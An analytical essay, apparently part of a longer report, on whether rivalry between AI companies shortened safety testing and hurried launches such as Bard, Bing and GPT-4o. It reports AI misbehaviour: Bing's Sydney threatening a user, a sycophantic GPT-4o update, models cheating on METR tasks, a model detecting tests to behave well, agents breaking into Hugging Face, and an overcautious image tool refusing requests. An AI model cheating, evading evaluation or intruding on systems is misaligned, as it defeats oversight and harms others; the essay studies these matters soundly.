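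Google responded to ChatGPT within weeks. Goldman (2025) recalls that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, warned that it could threaten the future of Search. In December 2022 the company declared a "code red", an internal emergency. By February, Google was "fast-tracking" the rollout of LaMDA, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023).

The fullest account of what followed is an April 2023 Bloomberg investigation, which Insurance Journal republished as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former workers and reviewed internal documents, which is more evidence than most other launches have left.

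Google scores its products in several categories before releasing them. In December 2022, the month of the code red, Google's AI governance lead, Jen Gennai, called a meeting of the group that upholds the company's AI principles. She suggested that it might have to compromise so that products could come out faster. Child safety would still need a score of 100%, but she said a product might not need 99% for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, and 80% or 85% could be enough for a launch.

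Bard, the chatbot built on LaMDA, alarmed many employees who tried it. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third found that its advice on scuba diving could kill. In February 2023, an employee called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many of them agreed that Bard often got simple facts badly wrong. In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they stated that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai overruled them, according to people familiar with the matter, and shortly afterwards Google opened Bard to the public as an "experiment". Employees said Google's leaders chose that word because they thought the public might forgive an experiment's faults.

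Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who judged that a limited experimental launch was appropriate with stronger guardrails and suitable disclaimers. She did not deny in her reply that the reviewers had advised against launching. A spokesman said that responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

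There is a strong case that OpenAI caused Google to release a chatbot sooner, because Google's behaviour before and after ChatGPT can be compared. Google kept a chatbot largely to itself for a year and a half, then released one to the public less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Google had the same chief executive throughout, and no new law or change of owner explains the shift.

ChatGPT threatened to take users from Google, but it also showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would put up with its mistakes. A company that learns this may launch simply because it now expects to make money, which is ordinary profit-seeking and not race pressure. Google's code red suggests that fear of losing users mattered more, since firms do not usually declare an emergency when they find a new way to make money. Google would also surely have welcomed a deal under which nobody launched,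 because it already dominated search.

The Google reviewers who objected to Bard had little power even before ChatGPT launched, and the launch made it easier to ignore them. Google had pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the two leaders of its ethical AI team, in the winter of 2020–21. Two employees said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. One former employee said that managers had discouraged work on fairness because it got in the way of "real work".

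Google also kept some control over when to release Bard. It announced Bard on 6 February, the day before Microsoft's event, but waited another six weeks to open it, and then only to people in the United States and Britain who joined a waiting list. In a promotional video for the announcement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, and Google's parent company then lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day.

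### Two Google failures in 2024

A year later, Google had two more embarrassments that critics blamed on haste. On 1 February 2024, it added image generation to Bard, which it was about to rename Gemini. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 got pictures of Black and Asian people in uniform, and the tool refused some requests for pictures of white people. Three weeks after the launch, Google stopped the tool from generating images of people.

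Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive responsible for Search, said that engineers had tuned the tool to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense, and that the model had become far more cautious than they intended. Sergey Brin, a co-founder, blamed a lack of thorough testing.

Google may have tested too little because it was rushing to catch up with ChatGPT, which had offered images for months. But companies also test badly when they aren't chasing a rival, and neither man mentioned a competitor. A measure against bias caused the problem, so a company that cared only about speed might have avoided it. Google then chose to hold back, keeping images of people switched off for about six months while its rivals went on offering them, though losing one chatbot feature was a small sacrifice.

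The other failure involved AI Overviews, the AI-generated answers that Google began showing above search results for all American users on 14 May 2024. Within days, users were sharing answers with absurd advice. One recommended glue to keep cheese on pizza, based on a joke on Reddit, and another recommended eating at least one small rock a day, based on an article in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. Liz Reid, the head of Search, said Google had tested the feature extensively, but that nothing compares with millions of people typing in unexpected questions. She said the company had since made more than a dozen technical improvements.

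Haste is harder to blame for the mistakes in Google's AI Overviews. Google had offered an earlier version to volunteers since May 2023, so the feature had a year of public testing before its launch. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before AI Overviews, but Google had set the date of its annual conference, where it launched the feature, well in advance. Competition from chatbots may explain why Google wanted such answers in Search, but it doesn't explain why Google hadn't trained the system to recognise jokes.

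### Microsoft, Bing and Sydney

Unlike Google, Microsoft had only a small share of the search market, with its search engine, Bing, at about 3% worldwide. On the day it unveiled Bing's chatbot version, Microsoft told investors that each extra percentage point of share in the search advertising market would bring in about $2 billion. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said in an interview that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance".

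Microsoft had warning that the chatbot could misbehave. It had been testing a chat feature in India, under the code name Sydney, since late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT appeared, a user there named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude. When she threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would believe her and that she was "irrelevant and doomed" (Mollman 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). Mollman could not independently confirm that the exchange was real, and Microsoft didn't comment on it, but the replies resemble those that other users later received. Another forum user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely (Matsakis 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). The customer service representative who answered the complaints didn't seem to know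 what the product was.

OpenAI also warned Microsoft about the risks of putting a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing, according to Business Standard's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. The summary included no response from Microsoft. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the matter, because Bing would compete with ChatGPT for users. Some Microsoft employees had already worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing, while others thought Bing could learn from how the public used ChatGPT. OpenAI's warning may therefore have been sincere, self-serving or both, and Microsoft had some reason to discount it.

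Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023 to a limited set of users. Within about ten days, the *New York Times* published a conversation in which the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Microsoft quickly capped conversations at five exchanges, after which users had to start again. Jordi Ribas, a Microsoft vice president, said that very long chats could confuse the model.

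Microsoft's account of its earlier tests changed several times. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Mikhail Parakhin, who ran advertising and web services, wrote that Sydney had operated in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". After the Indian complaints surfaced, he acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. A spokesperson then said lessons from India had helped inform the new Bing, although Microsoft had not mentioned those tests at the launch.

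In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this, then conceded that some small tests had included answers from an early version of the model.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had thoroughly assessed the technology before release, and by its own standards it may have. But Scott's defence looks weak, because someone had found the problem outside the lab and reported it eleven weeks before the launch. Extra weeks of testing would have helped little if nobody read the complaints. Parakhin's correction suggests carelessness as much as hurry, though a team under less pressure might have looked harder.

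Race pressure is not the best explanation for the timing of Microsoft's Bing launch. Microsoft was already building OpenAI's models into Bing before ChatGPT came out, and Google had no chatbot on the market when Microsoft launched. Documents from *Musk v. OpenAI* show how much Microsoft had staked on the partnership. In April 2022, Nadella wrote in an email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, GeekWire reported. In January 2023, a month before the launch, Smith sent the board a projection of a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion. These documents show ambition, a fear of depending on a partner and a hope of large profits, but none of them concerns the launch date.

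Made-up payoffs, in the same form as those for the earlier games, show how Microsoft could put pressure on Google while facing little pressure itself.

| Company | Both hold | Both ship | Google ships alone | Microsoft ships alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Google prefers to hold if Microsoft holds (5 instead of 4), because a chatbot that makes mistakes could harm its very profitable search engine. If Microsoft ships, Google does better by shipping too (3 instead of 0). Microsoft ships whatever Google does, and it would rather both companies ship than both hold, because if neither ships it is left with 3% of searches. An agreement to wait would therefore have suited Google but not Microsoft. OpenAI had no search business to protect, so it was probably in much the same position as Microsoft.

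The critic Gary Marcus accused Microsoft of forcing Google to abandon its caution. Microsoft did put pressure on Google, but Google had already declared its code red two months before the new Bing appeared. Microsoft's plans can explain why Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event, with a faulty video.

### Did the rush win Bing any users?

Bing gained little search share in 2023, even with its new AI features. It finished the year with about 3.4% of the world's searches, according to the web-traffic company StatCounter, a gain of less than one percentage point. Microsoft reported in March that Bing had passed 100 million daily users for the first time, but most of them had not stopped using Google. In June, Business Standard reported that the new Bing had come nowhere near the success of ChatGPT, which had become one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. That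 autumn, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella testified in the US government's search monopoly case against Google that he had overhyped what AI would do for Bing.

Microsoft's experience in search weakens the first premise of the argument for race pressure, that a lead over rivals is valuable. Microsoft released a chatbot in a search engine before Google did and gained almost nothing in search. Google came later, with a worse product and an embarrassing video, and kept about 90% of the market. Google could probably have worked on Bard for another two months without serious harm, although nobody at the company could have known that in February 2023. Samsung was reportedly considering making Bing the default search engine on its devices at the time, and losing one such contract could have cost Google far more than an embarrassing launch.

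OpenAI's lead did prove valuable. ChatGPT became the product people associated with AI, and Anthropic spent about three years catching up, according to Reuters. But this is one example, from a market that hadn't existed before, and OpenAI gained its lead with a product its own staff did not think highly of.

### OpenAI's own code red

By late 2025, OpenAI had the most to lose from a rival's launch. Google released Gemini 3 in November to strong reviews, and at the start of December Altman sent his staff a memo declaring a code red of his own. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that he wanted to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and better at personalisation, and that other projects would have to wait. He also promised a new reasoning model the following week that would beat Gemini, according to The Daily Upside's *Behind Sam Altman’s ‘Code Red’ Response to OpenAI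 Competitors’ Gains*. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

A journalist quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* cited sources familiar with OpenAI's plans, who said that the company had meant to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but had moved the date up because of pressure from competitors. They also said that the model was ready. The new date was supposed to be 9 December. OpenAI did not answer the journalist's questions before publication. The model launched two days after the predicted date, which suggests that the sources knew something about the schedule but doesn't confirm the reason they gave for the change.

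Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*) and that the company had been working on it for months (Fortune 2025). But she conceded that the extra resources for ChatGPT had helped with the release, and said only that they were "not the reason it's coming out this week in particular" (Windows Central, *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*).

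Her denial and the anonymous account can both be true, because a company can work on a model for months and still move the launch by a week or two when a rival does well. Nobody can build a frontier model in the ten days between a memo and a launch, so GPT-5.2 was not a direct product of the code red, but that doesn't settle whether the code red affected the launch date. OpenAI probably did bring the date forward, though by less than a month, since the original plan was also for December.

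Gemini 3's effect on OpenAI's priorities is much clearer, because the company's executives described it. Simo said the company uses a code red to tell staff where to concentrate resources and what can wait. Altman said that when a competitive threat appears, you want to "deal with it quickly". He also said Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, and that he expected to end the code red by January. OpenAI's reaction fits race pressure better than ordinary profit-seeking, which would have given it less reason to react to Google.

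OpenAI still planned to mark the end of the emergency with a second big product update in late January, so its releases were not going to slow much as the threat eased. Part of its pace comes from a preference for frequent launches that predates Gemini 3.

Rivals also affect what the companies decide to build. Three people told Reuters that around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers at Anthropic to reasoning models after he saw OpenAI's early success with them. These models work through a problem in steps before answering. A year later, when Anthropic's coding tool became popular, OpenAI put more resources into its own. Copying a successful product is normal in any industry and does not necessarily make a company less careful.

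It is unclear from published accounts of the code red whether OpenAI's safety testers lost any time to it. Moving the release date forward didn't reduce safety if GPT-5.2 had already passed its tests when Altman wrote his memo, but it may have reduced safety considerably if the remaining weeks of December were meant for more testing.

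## Has safety testing before release become shorter?

According to an April 2025 *Financial Times* report, testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4 before OpenAI launched it in March 2023, while some testers of its o3 model two years later had less than a week. Critics of the AI race often compare these two figures. Both may well be accurate, but they compare a long testing period for one model with the shortest testing period for the other.

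Published figures on testing time measure different things. Some count the days a developer's own staff spent testing, and others count the days outside evaluators had access to the model. Outside access usually overlaps with the developer's own testing, so a model that outsiders had for a week may have been tested for longer. The gap between the end of training and release is usually longer than either period, because the developer also uses it to fix faults, build the product and wait for a good launch date.

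Most of the figures come from or involve five outside evaluators. METR, a non-profit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio tests for dangerous knowledge of biology. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected many of the testing periods below from system cards and evaluators' reports, using an AI model for the research and checking only some of its results.

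| Model and release | Period | What it measures | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About 7 months | End of training to release | OpenAI |
| GPT-4 | 6 months | Testers' time | Unnamed people, to the *Financial Times* |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | "A number of weeks" | Outside testers' access | Google |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 1 week | Internal tests for catastrophic risks | Unnamed people, including an OpenAI representative, to the *Washington Post* |
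| GPT-4o | About 10 weeks | Outside testers' access to earlier versions before launch | Inferred from OpenAI's dates |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 6 days | METR's access until tests ended | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | About 1 week | Most of METR's work | METR |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days | METR's access to an earlier version | OpenAI and METR |
| o3, April 2025 | Under 1 week | Some testers' time | Unnamed people, to the *Financial Times* |
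| o3 | 15 days or 3 weeks | METR's work | OpenAI (15 days), METR (3 weeks) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 weeks | METR's work, with access from 4 weeks before release | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Under 1 week | AISI's and Apollo's access | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 2 weeks | METR's work | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8 days | AISI's tests | Anthropic |
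| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 working days | AISI's tests | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 8 days | SecureBio's tests | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | "Multiple weeks" | OpenAI's own attacks on its safeguards | OpenAI |

Testing periods got shorter after GPT-4, but most of the decline had happened by 2024. Since then, outside evaluators have had between three working days and about four weeks. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI's time with Anthropic's models rose from under a week to eight days, then fell to three working days. These are small samples, and miclchen warns that for many models that had outside testing, nobody published how long it lasted.

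The increase in METR's access is some evidence against the strong thesis. Competition hardly eased between February and August 2025, yet OpenAI gave METR two more weeks to work on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5. OpenAI evidently had some room in its schedule, at least for a model it regarded as important.

Almost all of these periods are short by the standard that the European Union has since adopted. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks, which just meets that standard, but spent only three of them on active testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., January 2026) found that evaluators still typically got days of access rather than weeks. Longer access lets evaluators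 design tests for the particular model and repeat the ones that went wrong. It also ties up the developer's staff and can disrupt a release schedule, the problem that a company in a race would most want to avoid.

### GPT-4o's single week

GPT-4o is the best-documented case of short safety testing, because someone on OpenAI's own testing team confirmed it. In July 2024, the *Washington Post*, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, cited three unnamed people who knew about the process. They said that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that some of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet it. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

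The model was OpenAI's first big opportunity to apply its Preparedness Framework for catastrophic risks. Testers fit the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees, although they expected the model to pass. An unnamed representative of the preparedness team agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to complete the tests.

Much of the preparation took place earlier. In April, the representative had discussed the tight schedule with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and other leaders. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team held rehearsals in the weeks before the launch and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises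 the company's leaders, that there would be little time to analyse them.

Under this plan, OpenAI could change the model but not the date. That was better than having no plan, since a bad result would have kept the new version from the public. But it left the advisers little time to question a result that looked doubtful, and people under pressure may be slow to call a result alarming. The representative said of the launch, "Let's not do it again." A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that OpenAI had cut corners, but she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said the company would allow more time in future.

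The outside testing was less hurried than the single week suggests. According to OpenAI's system card, it ran from early March to late June. Outsiders had therefore worked with earlier versions of GPT-4o for about ten weeks when the model launched on 13 May, and they continued testing for about six weeks afterward. OpenAI also held back some audio and video features while it continued its safety work, which shows that it could postpone at least part of a product.

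In September 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing sources, that OpenAI executives wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's annual conference, which began the day after the launch. Safety staff had nine days for the tests, worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. A later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, its ability to change people's beliefs. Some employees thought they could have dealt with this before launch with more time.

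This is among the clearest accounts of a rival's schedule reducing the time for safety work, though it also comes from anonymous sources. OpenAI was competing with Google's conference for publicity, and launching a week later would have drawn less attention but hardly threatened OpenAI's place in the industry. If the sources are right, competition influenced the launch date, but OpenAI could have chosen a later one.

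A correct persuasion result in May might not have stopped the launch of GPT-4o. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) scored the model's persuasion risk as medium, and OpenAI's rule allowed it to deploy models scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would stop assessing models for this risk before release and rely instead on its terms of use and on monitoring after release (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Removing a category of tests reduces the amount of testing before release, but a count of days would miss that reduction.

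Later that month, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said its standard tests and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. More time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to investigate what those testers had noticed.

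### The *Financial Times* report

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the *Financial Times* published Cristina Criddle's report on the company's testing. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces the text. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's tests told the newspaper that the tests had become less thorough and that staff and outside groups lacked the time and resources to find and reduce risks. The article's complaints vary in strength.

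The best-known complaint about o3's testing is that testers had too little time. Not all of them had less than a week, since METR had at least 15 days, but METR also considered its time short. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had tried the model only with simple *scaffolds*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task, and expected that more effort would bring out better performance. If a test doesn't bring out a model's best performance, a dangerous model can look safe.

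One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. If o3 had capabilities that were similarly hard to find, its testers probably could not have found them before release. But GPT-4 was a large step beyond any model the public had used, and its testers were still working out how to test such models. Later testers could start with the methods that GPT-4's testers had developed.

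A more serious complaint concerned OpenAI's promise to build customised versions of its models to find out how far someone could misuse them. The article reported that OpenAI had done this only to a limited extent, with an older and weaker model. Customising here means *fine-tuning* a model, or training it further on specialised material, such as virology. Testing a fine-tuned model gives a better idea of the worst case, because an ordinary model may fail a test simply because nobody has trained it for the task. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini mentioned a biological task that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve but gave no such results for newer models.

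People familiar with these tests said they were expensive because they required outside experts, special datasets, engineers and computing power. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the original promise but said the public deserved to know if the company was not keeping it. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning tests and that it was confident its methods were the best available. This does not explain why the company had reported results only for an older model.

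The last complaint was that OpenAI tested *checkpoints*, versions saved during training, and then improved the model further before release. A former member of its technical staff called this bad practice. OpenAI said that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched. Checkpoint testing is common. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers can start before the model is finished and repeat only the tests that later changes might affect, but a company under pressure might skip the repeats.

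OpenAI responded to the general charge by saying that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When OpenAI released o3, its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. That conclusion cannot settle the dispute, because the critics doubted that the tests were good enough to determine whether a model had reached the threshold.

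The article's eight sources make a strong case that testing had become shorter, but a much weaker one about the reason. They blamed "competitive pressures", and the newspaper named Meta, Google and xAI as the competition. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the story, added DeepSeek. But no source tied the o3 schedule to a particular launch by any of these companies. The o3 tester who called the haste reckless blamed growing demand for the technology, which sounds more like ordinary profit-seeking. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, did say that companies were under pressure to race each other, but he had left OpenAI a year earlier.

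### Late and missing system cards

Testing leaves a public trace in system cards, so late or missing cards offer a second measure of haste. In the White House commitments of July 2023, OpenAI and Google had promised to publish reports on all significant new models. The gaps between launch and publication were sometimes long:

| Model | Public release | System or model card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
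| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | n/a |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro an "experimental" release and said a model card would follow when the model became generally available. It had also called Bard an experiment. Anyone could use the new model, though, so the label made no difference to the risk. Critics were dissatisfied with the six-page card Google published in April because it gave so little detail about the safety tests. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, saw the card, together with the reports about OpenAI, as a sign of a race to the bottom.

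OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke later argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was less intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already documented. This is a reasonable argument for a shorter card but a less convincing one for publishing none, since GPT-4.1 was better than its predecessors at writing code and many developers would build products on it. OpenAI did publish some safety results for the model a month after release.

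xAI launched Grok 4 without any card. Dan Hendrycks, its safety adviser, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not initially publish the results. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company in public for this. Their complaints are a small example of rivals trying to pull a competitor's standards up, and xAI did publish a card about a month later, although it may have planned to anyway.

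A company that publishes a card late may still have run the tests. Writing up results takes time, and a company in a hurry can release the model first and write them up afterwards. But outsiders can't challenge results they haven't seen, and millions of people may be using the model by the time the card is published. None of the three companies attributed its delay to a rival. Race pressure would explain the delays, but so would the simpler fact that few customers choose a model because of its card.

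The record in 2026 is mixed. OpenAI offered GPT-5.4 Pro as a separate product, but its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover it. In June, however, OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) the day it opened the model to a small group of partners, weeks before the planned general release.

### Can fewer days give as much scrutiny?

OpenAI's point about efficiency has some merit. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, and once testers have found a way around a model's safeguards, they can automatically try it on every later version. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it launched in September 2026, and also used AI attackers to look for new weaknesses. Automation helps evaluators too. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI monitor read GPT-5's reasoning and caught many cases of the model cheating on its tasks. People could not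 have read that much in three weeks.

Testers can also reuse much of what they learned from the last model if the new one is only slightly better. METR made this argument formally for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, using a measure called the *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The new model's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, up from about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Under pessimistic assumptions, METR projected that the trend would reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, still below the 20 hours it considered the minimum for the catastrophic risks it was studying. With this approach, a two-week test can cover several months of releases as long as progress stays on trend.

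METR could not rule out a break in the trend, and it relied on assurances from OpenAI that it had not independently verified, including that OpenAI had shared any techniques known to drastically improve the model's performance. Such information makes a short test much more useful but makes the outside evaluator more dependent on the developer.

The published figures only partly support the idea that outside testing simply moved from one long period into several short ones. The testing periods METR states for OpenAI's o1 models, GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max add up to about 11 weeks over 14 months, less than half of the six months reported for GPT-4 alone. Other groups also tested these models, so the total effort may have been greater.

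A day of testing may also reveal less than it used to, because models have become harder to test. When METR evaluated OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, many of the models' failures looked fixable, but METR ran out of time to fix them and so could not confidently say how capable the models were. Capability is even harder to measure when a model cheats. Counting successful cheating as success rather than failure raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon by about 40%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. Seven months later, the same choice raised GPT-5.6 Sol's at least 23-fold, from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, and METR (2026) did not regard any of its figures for Sol as robust.

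Testing is also harder when a model can detect that it is being tested, because it may behave well only for the test. Apollo encountered this with Claude Opus 4.6 and gave no formal assessment, because it concluded that learning much about the model's intentions would require new experiments that would take significant time. A related concern is that OpenAI reported lower "monitorability" for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The term means roughly how easily observers can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does.

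More efficient testing explains part of the shorter testing periods but probably not all of it, because some of the people who tested GPT-4o and o3 objected to the reduced time. Their objections deserve particular weight because they knew which checks they had left out.

### Outside access in 2026

Judging by the published testing periods, outside evaluators did not get more time in the first half of 2026. For Claude Opus 4.6, AISI had three working days and CAISI had a week. A few months earlier, Anthropic had described the arrangements for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". SecureBio had eight days to test two checkpoints of GPT-5.5. In three days, an institute can run tests it has already prepared, but it has little time to investigate unexpected results.

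Evaluators' access improved more in quality than in length. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and information about incidents inside the company. METR called the arrangement an excellent step forward. It had also signed a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review its report before publication. METR said that OpenAI had not used the review to change METR's conclusions, but could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. It therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

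OpenAI's own testing appears to have become longer that summer. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff spent "multiple weeks" finding and fixing the model's weaknesses. The US government proposed the limited preview that followed. This was in June. The incident that most changed the company's approach came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities.

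In August, OpenAI said that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework, and that it was slowing the release to add safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). It then ran further evaluations. During testing, Astra found two previously unknown software flaws and combined them into an attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company began the release two days later. OpenAI delayed Astra's release for testing, whereas it had compressed GPT-4o's testing to meet a launch date.

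One model is not enough to show that the trend has reversed. OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be careful with Astra because its own agents had recently carried out an attack, and a later launch does not by itself give outsiders more time to test. Better evidence would be a release that did not follow a scandal and for which evaluators got the four weeks that the European code recommends.

The Hugging Face attack also showed a limit of longer pre-release testing. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for that test, so the testing itself put another company at risk. OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training as well as before launch. METR had already warned in its GPT-5 report that a model can become dangerous before its public release. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR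 added that evaluators cannot tell from conventional pre-release tests whether a model has become safer or has only learned to avoid detection. To find out, they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Anthropic and OpenAI promised roughly that in September, when they agreed to take in embedded evaluators.

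## Have developers loosened their safety commitments because of rivals?

A bad test result delays a model's release only if the company is prepared to act on it. Developers state in their safety frameworks how they intend to respond to such results, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both included rules that take competitors into account. The versions of these frameworks are public and dated, so changes to them are easier to trace than the motives for a launch.

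A framework links an ability dangerous enough to need special care (the threshold) to a test for it, a safeguard, and a consequence if the safeguard is missing. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it could help people with basic technical training create known weapons. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the scores and can ask for slower checks, such as attacks by experts or laboratory studies. A High model needs stricter security during development and safeguards against misuse before release.

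OpenAI promised to halt further development at the "Critical" threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model at that threshold might carry out every step of making a biological weapon without human help. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendations, though a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

The April 2025 framework contains a short section on "marginal risk". It covers the case in which another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, on these conditions:

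- It can rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

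The reasoning applies even if OpenAI loses no customers to rivals. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's model, strict safeguards at OpenAI inconvenience honest users and protect hardly anyone. But OpenAI says the last condition is there to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", so it evidently saw that such a clause could lead to one.

The requirement to stay more protective than a rival would restrain OpenAI little if the rival's safeguards were weak. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attempts at misuse and the rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could drop to 41% and still meet the requirement. The real limit is therefore OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk. The more careless the rival is, the easier it becomes for OpenAI to conclude that loosening its safeguards would add little risk, because determined attackers will already be using the rival's model.

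When OpenAI's advisory group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. OpenAI attached none of the clause's conditions to this step, so a careless rival could make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI announcing anything.

The thresholds for judging a model dangerous are better protected from competition. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with making biological and chemical weapons with the help available from 2021 tools, so a rival's release can affect how OpenAI responds to a dangerous model but not whether the model counts as dangerous.

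### Anthropic's pledge to pause

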